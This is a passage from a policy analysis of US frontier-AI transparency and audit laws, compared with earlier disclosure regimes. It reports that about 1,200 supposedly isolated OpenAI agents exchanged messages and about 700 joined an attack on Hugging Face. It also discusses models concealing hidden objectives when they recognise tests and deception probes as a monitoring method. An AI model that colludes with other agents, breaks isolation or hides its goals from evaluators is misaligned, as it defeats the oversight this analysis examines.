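The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, and a ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had the most reason to conclude that the law didn't apply, because a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit. A discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day, which is $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

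More audits appeared over time. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the first six months, and Metaxa and co-authors (2025) had found 116 by early November 2024. They report extensive difficulty finding the audits, and the city keeps no central register.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential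 problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Britain's modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies that do business in the country and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. The act suggests six topics, such as policies, risks and staff training, but doesn't require any of them, and a company may comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The only sanction is a court order to publish, which a minister would have to request, and no minister appears to have done so.

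Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss (2019), who reviewed the UK's Modern Slavery Act for the government, estimated that 40% of the companies it covered were not complying at all. They had to estimate because the government had no full list of those companies. The Financial Reporting Council's *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022) looked at 100 listed companies and found that about one in ten had no statement. Only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read, and about a quarter of the companies reported results on any measure of whether their efforts worked.

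Large listed companies seem to publish more reliably than others, probably because somebody would notice if they didn't. Frontier developers are at least as conspicuous, so most of them will probably publish something too. But being conspicuous did much less to improve what companies wrote. Having a director sign the statement didn't help much either, since a director can safely sign one that asserts almost nothing. Officer certification may therefore not improve a vague safety disclosure.

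### Risk factors in American annual reports

Since December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed American companies to describe their main risks in a separate section of the annual report. For years the SEC told companies to leave out risks that could apply to any company. Companies had a reason to list many risks anyway, because a 1995 statute protects many forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings.

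*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for virtually all the growth. But the risk factor sections were still informative. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors responded to what they wrote. Both findings can be right, since a section can contain new information that is hard to find among copied text.

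For *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to measure how specific each company's risk-factor section was, counting names, places, dates and amounts as a share of all its words. To take an invented example, "We depend on key suppliers" would score zero, while "In 2025 one factory in Hsinchu made 80% of our chips" would score highly. When a section was more specific, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to assess the company's risks. Anyone could run the same count on AI developers' safety frameworks, although a developer could inflate its score by adding irrelevant names and dates.

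Fear of lawsuits seems to have been one of two things that made companies more specific. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that while risk factors were still voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued updated their warnings more and wrote them more readably. After the SEC made the section compulsory, companies at lower risk largely caught up. This is some of the better evidence that a mandate can improve the quality of the writing in disclosures as well as increase the amount.

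The other was a letter from the SEC, whose staff read annual reports and write to companies whose disclosures they find inadequate. The letters later become public. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that had received no letter rewrote their risk factors more, and made them more specific, if the SEC had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. The SEC doesn't choose which companies to write to at random, so some of these companies might have rewritten their risk factors anyway. Still, a letter costs far less than a lawsuit, and in an industry as small as frontier AI every developer would read it.

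### How Facebook reported 886 complaints

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came fully into force in January 2018. It required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months that included how many complaints they received and how many led to a removal. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the first reports.

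| Network | Complaints, January to June 2018 | Complaints, July to December 2018 | Where users found the NetzDG complaint option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | In the ordinary tool for flagging a post |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | In the ordinary tool for flagging a post |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 | Behind a separate link beside the company's legal notice |

Facebook had the most users of the three and by far the fewest complaints. People who objected to a post naturally used the button next to it, which sent a complaint under Facebook's own rules, and Facebook did not count that as a complaint under the law. Users who found the legal form saw a warning that false statements could be punishable, though Heldt points out that the rule in question doesn't cover statements to a private company. The form kept the count low, but nobody has shown that Facebook designed it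 to do so.

Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million on 2 July 2019 for underreporting hate speech complaints (DW, *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*, 2019). *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (Drabiniok, 2019) says the office concluded that Facebook's report was incomplete after noticing discrepancies with another document, in which Facebook described how it enforced its own rules. The maximum fine was €5 million for a faulty report and €50 million for failing to handle complaints properly. Facebook disputed the finding and argued that the law was unclear, but told the Associated Press (2019) that the notice had provided "some helpful new guidance".

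Facebook had a point that the law was unclear, since it required an "easily recognisable" complaints procedure without explaining what that meant on a screen. Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency*, connect the case with manipulative design, in which a page's layout steers what users do. A regulator that checks only the published number of complaints would miss such steering.

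Starting in the second half of 2020, Facebook gradually added a link to the legal complaint form next to each post. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2021) lists 77,671 complaints for the first half of 2021, about 155 times as many as in the second half of 2018. Other things also changed in those years, but it is hard to think of one that would explain most of the rise.

The fine was an exception. In a statement to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the Federal Office of Justice said it had opened about 1,440 NetzDG proceedings by the end of May 2020 but had imposed only one fine, which was not yet final.

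Incident reports on AI models could go wrong in the same way. A developer that searches its logs for runaway agents will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints, and will therefore look more dangerous. California's law doesn't specify how thoroughly developers must search. Compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI has proposed, would make the counts more comparable if the rule also defined what the monitoring had to cover.

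### Restaurant grades and mine safety

The best-known success is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. Health inspectors there had long scored restaurants out of 100, but few diners saw the scores. In 1998 the county introduced grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for 90 or above, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared cities within the county that adopted the cards at different times, and cities that made them compulsory with those that did not. It also compared hospital records from Los Angeles with those from the rest of California. Inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

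That last figure has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the cards were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. The original method also produced the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

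The rise in scores is also open to doubt. An inspector who likes the owner can turn an 89 into a 90, which is enough to change the grade. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) found that almost every restaurant in San Diego earned an A, and that in New York a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of its next score.

Mine safety offers stronger evidence. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, which also contains the conflict-minerals rule, required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records, including citations written by federal inspectors, were already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the mines of listed companies with mines that did not have to report. Citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative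 to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, and that alone may have made listed companies more careful. The result is still striking because the law only put public information in front of investors and executives who had not been looking for it.

### Creative compliance and symbolic compliance

Doreen McBarnet, a scholar of law and society, studied how companies obey a rule while defeating its purpose, which she called "creative compliance". In *Creative Accounting and the Cross-Eyed Javelin Thrower*, McBarnet and Whelan (1999) describe British companies that wanted to keep debts out of their accounts. The law made a company include the debts of its subsidiaries, and it defined a subsidiary by formal tests of ownership and control. Lawyers and accountants therefore set up firms that the company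 controlled in practice but that failed those tests. The company could then legally leave those firms' debts out of its accounts, which misled readers.

Creative compliance requires a clear line that companies can design around. Under Local Law 144, an employer can leave the law's scope by giving a software score slightly less weight. SB 53 may also have such a line, if developers can keep their stricter promises outside the binding framework.

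The pattern is different when laws are vague. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) examines how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without specifying what compliance required. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, policies and grievance procedures. Some of these helped, but others were only symbols of compliance, even though many managers sincerely believed in them. Over time, judges began to treat the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect written the legal standard themselves.

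Edelman's account fits the modern slavery statements well, and it should worry anyone who relies on safety frameworks. A developer with a framework, a safety committee and a responsible officer has everything a court might expect to see. If judges accept these as proof of reasonable care, the public could be worse off than with no framework, because the developer would have gained a defence without reducing any risk.

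Internal structures can change outcomes. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American employers over three decades. Making particular people responsible for bringing women and minorities into management worked considerably better than diversity training, which had little effect. For a safety framework, this suggests asking who can stop a release and whether that person has ever done so.

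A legislature faces a tradeoff between McBarnet's finding that precise rules invite creative compliance and Edelman's finding that vague rules invite symbolic compliance. This is another reason to back precise questions with a general duty not to mislead, as Rule 12b-20 does in securities law. McBarnet's cases suggest that courts will sometimes have to enforce a rule's purpose over its wording, and companies will then complain, with some justice, that they could not have known what the rule required.

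### When people use what companies disclose

Neither theory explains why the mine records worked. Fung, Graham and Weil come closer in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They examined 18 disclosure policies, which Shen and colleagues note were frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. Their central finding is that disclosure works when it becomes "embedded" in people's existing routines. People must get the information while they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and they must have a real alternative. The company then has to notice their choices and find it worthwhile to respond.

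Diners see a restaurant's grade card at the door, when they can still easily go elsewhere, whereas modern slavery statements sit at the foot of company websites, where shoppers don't open them while buying clothes. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the Los Angeles grade cards as a leading success, so the doubts about the illness figures weaken one of their best examples. But diners may still have used the cards to choose restaurants, even if illness didn't measurably change.

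### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI laws compare best with earlier disclosure laws in making clear which companies must comply. Under Local Law 144 and the Modern Slavery Act, outsiders had to guess. A threshold of 10^26 operations is harder to dispute than the weight an employer gives to a score, which helps determine whether Local Law 144 applies. New York and Illinois will also keep registers, and there are so few large developers that a missing document is obvious. Some null compliance remains under these laws, however. If a developer publishes no new transparency report after an update, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or reasonably judged the change too small to require one.

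Restaurants and mines disclosed facts that inspectors had established through scores and citations. Facebook counted its own complaints, and frontier developers run most of their own tests. The Facebook case suggests a partial remedy that takes little effort: comparing everything a company publishes or files on the same subject. It worked there because two documents covered overlapping facts. A regulator could create such overlaps on purpose, for instance by asking both the developer and its outside testers how many attempts a test allowed.

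Frontier disclosures have few readers, but many of them are experts, and dense technical detail deters them much less than it would deter a diner. However, an expert who finds a weak test can do little more than publish a criticism. Customers can change suppliers, but that helps only with dangers to customers. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the model, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing another. Disclosure about catastrophic risk therefore depends much more on regulators, insurers, investors and large business customers than restaurant grades do. New York City's bad experience with 32 published audits shows why the regulator needs staff who can understand the disclosures it receives.

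**The harm must be common enough to count.** Frontier AI fails this condition almost completely. The Los Angeles restaurant study had many hospital admissions to draw on, and a single outbreak still spoiled its result. If a disclosure law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a decade without one would rise from about 90% to 95%, so researchers could learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the law worked. Developers also can't learn from frequent feedback, as restaurants can.

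Researchers will have to measure things that are easier to observe, such as whether promised safeguards were running, how quickly developers fixed faults that testers reported, and how often they delayed a release after a bad result. These are imperfect substitutes, because a developer could do well on all of them while testing for the wrong danger. Safety test results are also harder to grade than restaurant hygiene. Two competent laboratories can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a letter grade like those given to restaurants would hide the disagreement.

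## Who checks whether a disclosure is true?

Frontier developers themselves establish most of the facts they disclose, and the main criticism of SB 53 is that nobody has to check them. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that the law requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. Its examples of failed disclosure are less persuasive than the objection. Financial reports did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity, but neither fact shows what would have happened without them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the narrower complaint that, without compulsory outside checks, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

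Supporters of SB 53 can accept much of this and still defend the law as a first step. ARI calls it a good first step, and quotes Governor Newsom, who signed it, as saying it "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's gap analysis describes SB 53 as what was politically achievable in California after the stricter SB 1047 failed. That defence is reasonable as long as further steps follow, and Illinois and California have each taken one since.

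### The Illinois audit

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with Illinois's act. The delay gives would-be auditors about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that has hired a few specialists could qualify. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing for a detailed body of rules. Frontier AI has no comparable rules yet, so the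 first auditors will partly decide for themselves what a proper audit involves.

The developer still chooses its auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the findings. The act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or provide for any agency to license auditors or inspect their work.

The audit covers the section of the act on the safety framework, the transparency reports, the confidential summaries of internal use and the ban on false statements. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who can compare those confidential summaries with the full assessments behind them. The audit does not cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers. An auditor would check whether a developer had followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but not whether it had told the state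 about an incident within 72 hours.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. For security reasons, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable when the material describes how to defeat a safeguard, but they make it harder for the auditor to show later what a conclusion was based on.

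The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

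The developer must publish the report with "appropriate redactions", together with a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted version. They can request access to the report, but the act lets the developer keep its redactions even then. An official who wanted the full text would probably have to open an investigation and demand it. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

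Skipping the audit can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A bad audit result carries no penalty of its own, although it would help the Attorney General build a case. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or 2029.

Illinois will let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

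### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about who checks AI systems. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization that, for example, misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest.

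SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organizations, but it gives them a modest reason to do so. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit performed to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive, so an audit is not a safe harbour. An audit that finds serious faults would also be relevant, however, and a developer that expects such findings can choose not to commission the audit. New York City's law on hiring software left employers with bad results a similar option.

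The other law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit whether companies' AI controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out such an audit from 1 January 2029 without joining a public registry. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the same area at the client within the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the client a few days later.

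The best provision in AB 1405 requires the auditor to state in its report which matters within the audit's scope it did not assess, and to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. A developer that let the auditor see only five of twelve test logs could not then present the result as an unqualified pass without contradicting the report. However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it.

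California will have a registry of auditors, but frontier developers won't have to use them. Illinois will require audits without having a registry, though it could make up for this fairly easily by accepting only auditors that California or a similar authority has approved.

### What employees can report

Employees see things that an outside auditor would not think to ask about. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff, whom it calls "covered employees", for reporting a suspected violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act, but not reports to journalists.

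Suppose an engineer in a developer's billing department learns that the company never hired the safety reviewers its framework requires. SB 53's own whistleblower protections don't cover her, because safety isn't her job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported the breach to the authorities, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. But if the framework didn't require reviewers, she would have no violation to report, and the general law would probably not protect her. SB 53 would still protect a member of the safety team who reported that the lack of reviewers posed a substantial danger.

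The safety team's report might achieve little, though. If the developer had followed its framework, made no misleading statements and filed everything on time, the Attorney General would know about the danger but would have no violation of SB 53 to sue over.

California's legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protection, and AB 1405 fills a small part of that gap. From 2029, it protects an audit firm's employees who report that the firm itself is breaking the rules for auditors.

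Illinois copied most of California's provisions and added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients for protected reports. It also lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing hotline for workplace complaints. The act exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, but it appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports made under section 30, which has nothing to do with employees, while the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career should not have to rely on that.

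### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have also volunteered to let outsiders in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company on 12 September to embedded third-party evaluators, who would work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

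Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss, such as a safeguard that staff switch off for a week. Their usefulness will depend on whether they see unreleased models, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and who can dismiss them. It is unclear how far Anthropic or OpenAI has put its pledge into practice. The pledges create no legal duty by themselves, but if either company wrote the commitment into the safety framework it designates under SB 53, removing the evaluators would violate the act, at least until the company amended the framework.

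METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the value of access and its cost. The nonprofit evaluator reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Outsiders could not have learned this from anything OpenAI had to publish. But *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

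METR could hardly have avoided using a model, since a person who spent one minute on each of 70,000 items would need almost 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. The free credits don't prove that the findings were lenient, and the findings did embarrass OpenAI. But OpenAI could have refused to provide the credits, and could refuse next time. The credits alone were worth 40% of Illinois's maximum penalty for skipping a first audit, so a thorough technical audit might well cost more than the fine. A law that requires audits should probably also require the developer to supply the computing power.

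### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

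A company that never appoints an auditor, or dismisses one after a bad report, breaks no law. But a large frontier developer would probably violate the ban on false statements in California's SB 53 if it announced that an external auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk when none had.

### Following the rules and having good rules

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, or whether the framework is good enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls the first task "compliance assurance" and the second "adequacy assurance" in its blueprint for a federal law.

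Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented developer whose framework required trained staff to review flagged conversations within an hour, changes the rule so that one employee must review them every Friday. At the end of the year, an auditor finds from the records that the employee did so on all 52 Fridays, so Tarnbrook passes. But if the filter flags a conversation on a Saturday about growing a dangerous virus, nobody reads it for six days, and the user can spend that time rephrasing the question until something gets past the filter. A biosecurity specialist would have to judge the rule inadequate.

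Illinois requires only the compliance audit. The auditor must suggest improvements to the developer's policies "for ensuring compliance", and a candid auditor might mention the Friday rule anyway, but the act does not require an opinion on it. ARI goes further, arguing that under SB 53, whose framework duty Illinois copied, a company could lawfully publish a framework that in effect promises to do almost nothing about these risks. That is slightly overstated, since a flat refusal to do anything would arguably not meet either act's definition of a framework, though Tarnbrook's Friday rule would.

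A compliance audit is still worth having because it would catch a developer that hired no reviewers, which is a fairly serious failure. But the result is easy to misread, because most people who hear that a developer passed its safety audit will assume the auditor judged the model to be safe.

The European Commission comes closer to checking adequacy, because it can evaluate a model itself and order changes. No American state has given an official the job of checking adequacy.

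### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Even a regulator with full access would face a technical limit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments increasingly want evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. The table gives their view of four kinds of claim, with invented examples.

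| Claim | Example | Are behavioural tests enough? |
|---|---|---|
| An ability is present | "The model can find security flaws in this browser." | Yes |
| Bias or robustness stays within a limit | "Error rates for men and women differ by less than two points." | Yes |
| No hidden objective | "The model is not secretly trying to preserve itself." | No |
| No deception | "The model does not mislead its developer." | No |

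If one model has no hidden objective and another conceals one whenever it recognizes a test, both will give the same answers, so evaluators cannot tell them apart from the test record.

Passing tests is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective if the model would be good at concealing one. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes 100 tests. If a model with a hidden objective would conceal it perfectly, the chance is still 5%. If it would slip up in one test out of 50, it would pass all 100 only about 13% of the time, and the chance falls to about 0.7%. The developer can't tell from the test results which case applies.

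Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on tests, without certainty, and critics can cite this as a precedent for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. Neither is true of frontier AI yet. The calculation suggests a compromise. Behavioural tests become more informative if testers can make them harder for the model to recognize.

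To support claims of absence, they say, a verifier would also need evidence from inside the model. They propose combining three sources:

- a linear probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, for example one that accompanies deception
- activation patching, in which researchers alter part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the training produced the pattern

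An independent verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, including failures. Early results are encouraging, but false alarms are a problem when deception is rare. In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At that rate, if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the probes will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

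Seth and Sankarapu consider the simpler analyses in this method feasible for models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but full activation patching in a secure environment cannot yet be done on the largest models. They concede that a developer might train a model to produce reassuring internal patterns, and that the method's measurements could become another form of evidence that looks stronger than it is. For now they want the method tried voluntarily rather than required by law.

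Seth and Sankarapu wrongly state that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, and their view that it presumes evidence about a model's inner workings is open to question. The act only requires developers to summarize the assessments they made. A developer can truthfully report that a model showed no sign of deception in 300 tests, but those tests don't justify claiming that it never deceives anyone. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that legal texts be explicit about what behavioural tests can establish. Legislators could go further and require developers to state the limits of each test they report.

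Much of what these laws require developers to disclose concerns the company's conduct, which ordinary records can prove. For example, checking whether a developer had the reviewers it described doesn't require examining the model.

### Proposals for standards and government examiners

By 2026 the debate in Washington had moved beyond disclosure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. ARI's own blueprint would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would still publish safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them, covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

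Government examiners would then check both compliance and adequacy. Some would test the models, and others would inspect each company's practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI wants both because testing can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test.

Private auditors would help only once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed, and ARI accepts that this may never happen. Its safeguards address the incentives that Illinois leaves in place:

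- Developers would pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator.
- An auditor could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer.
- Auditors would have to rotate.
- In the final phase, the government would assign one of the two auditors for each type of risk.

Judging whether a framework is adequate would always remain the government's job. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

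Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and would report any material change within four business days. Where possible, they would give figures an examiner could check, such as the share of AI-produced work that a human reviewed. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours and could ask a court to extend the order.

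The blueprint addresses most of the complaints about SB 53 but has its own problems. The regulator would base new minimum standards partly on the best measures that developers had shown to be feasible, and could never lower the level of protection. A company that invented a costly new safeguard might therefore keep quiet about it to stop it becoming compulsory. The government would also have to define what counts as an adequate framework, a judgement that legislators chose disclosure to avoid. In response, ARI proposes revising the standards on a fixed cycle as the evidence improves.

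Staffing may be the hardest part. Examiners would need to understand frontier models about as well as the people who build them, and those people can earn far more at the companies. ARI proposes special hiring and pay powers like those of national laboratories. Without those powers, examiners might do no better than the New York City officials who reviewed the audits of hiring software.

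## Which general laws reach misleading safety statements, and what has been enforced?

Laws older than SB 53 already prohibit American companies, including AI developers, from misleading their customers or investors. American officials have so far relied on those laws instead of SB 53. California has sued OpenAI under the state's general consumer law, but by early December 2026 its Attorney General appears to have brought no public action under SB 53.

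| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys; private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful or unfair business practice, or one likely to deceive the public | Court orders and restitution; officials can also win up to $2,500 per violation |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Commission | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices | An order to stop, often with outside assessments; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |
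| Federal securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A material falsehood or half-truth; for most fraud claims, also intent or recklessness | Damages for investors; penalties and court orders for the SEC |
| An agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general who signed it | A breach of its terms | Usually an order to comply, depending on the agreement |

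Apart from securities law, none of these general laws requires a developer to publish anything about catastrophic risk, so a company that says little has little exposure under them. SB 53 makes them more useful because officials can also apply them to the statements in every framework and transparency report.

### State consumer law

California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, a public prosecutor has to show that it was likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike ordinary fraud, this doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said.

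This is broader than SB 53's false-statement clause. It has no exception for honest and reasonable mistakes, is not limited to catastrophic risk, and applies to companies of any size, including the smaller frontier developers that SB 53's penalty section does not cover.

The penalty per violation is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. The California Attorney General's earlier case, *People v. Hyundai*, describes the penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition, although the court still chooses the amount.

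Private parties can seek court orders and restitution but not penalties. A 2004 ballot measure requires them to have lost money or property because of the practice. They can base a claim on a breach of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue, unless the legislature has ruled this out. A customer who lost money because a developer ignored its framework might therefore try to use SB 53 in a private case. That is an inference, and a court would have to decide whether SB 53, which reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General, also bars private claims for other remedies.

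### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy, it treats safety claims as material, so a developer would struggle to argue that customers did not care whether such a claim was true. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the developer intended to deceive.

The Commission's 2020 case against the video-call company Zoom suggests what an AI case might look like. The Commission alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which only the people on a call can unlock, while keeping keys that could unlock the calls. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but had to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. A similar settlement would subject a frontier developer to the kind of outside check that California's legislature removed from SB 53.

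A company that breaks such an order can face much heavier consequences. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. But the Commission usually cannot obtain a fine for a first deceptive statement, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* removed the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry appears to have produced no complaint or settlement by early December.

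### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

California also has a direct agreement with OpenAI. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. He could therefore bargain over the terms when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial business into a public benefit corporation.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated OpenAI for a year and a half. On 28 October 2025, Bonta announced that he had secured concessions to protect the charitable assets, ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and keep OpenAI in California (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California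 attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

An agreement like this can go further than a disclosure law because an official can negotiate duties for one company that a legislature would hesitate to impose on a whole industry. But it requires unusual leverage, which Attorney General Bonta had because OpenAI began as a charity and needed his cooperation. He would not have it over most of OpenAI's competitors. Normally only the parties can enforce an agreement, so outsiders have to persuade the Attorney General to act. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, asked him to examine whether the OpenAI Foundation was keeping its commitments and whether they were sufficient.

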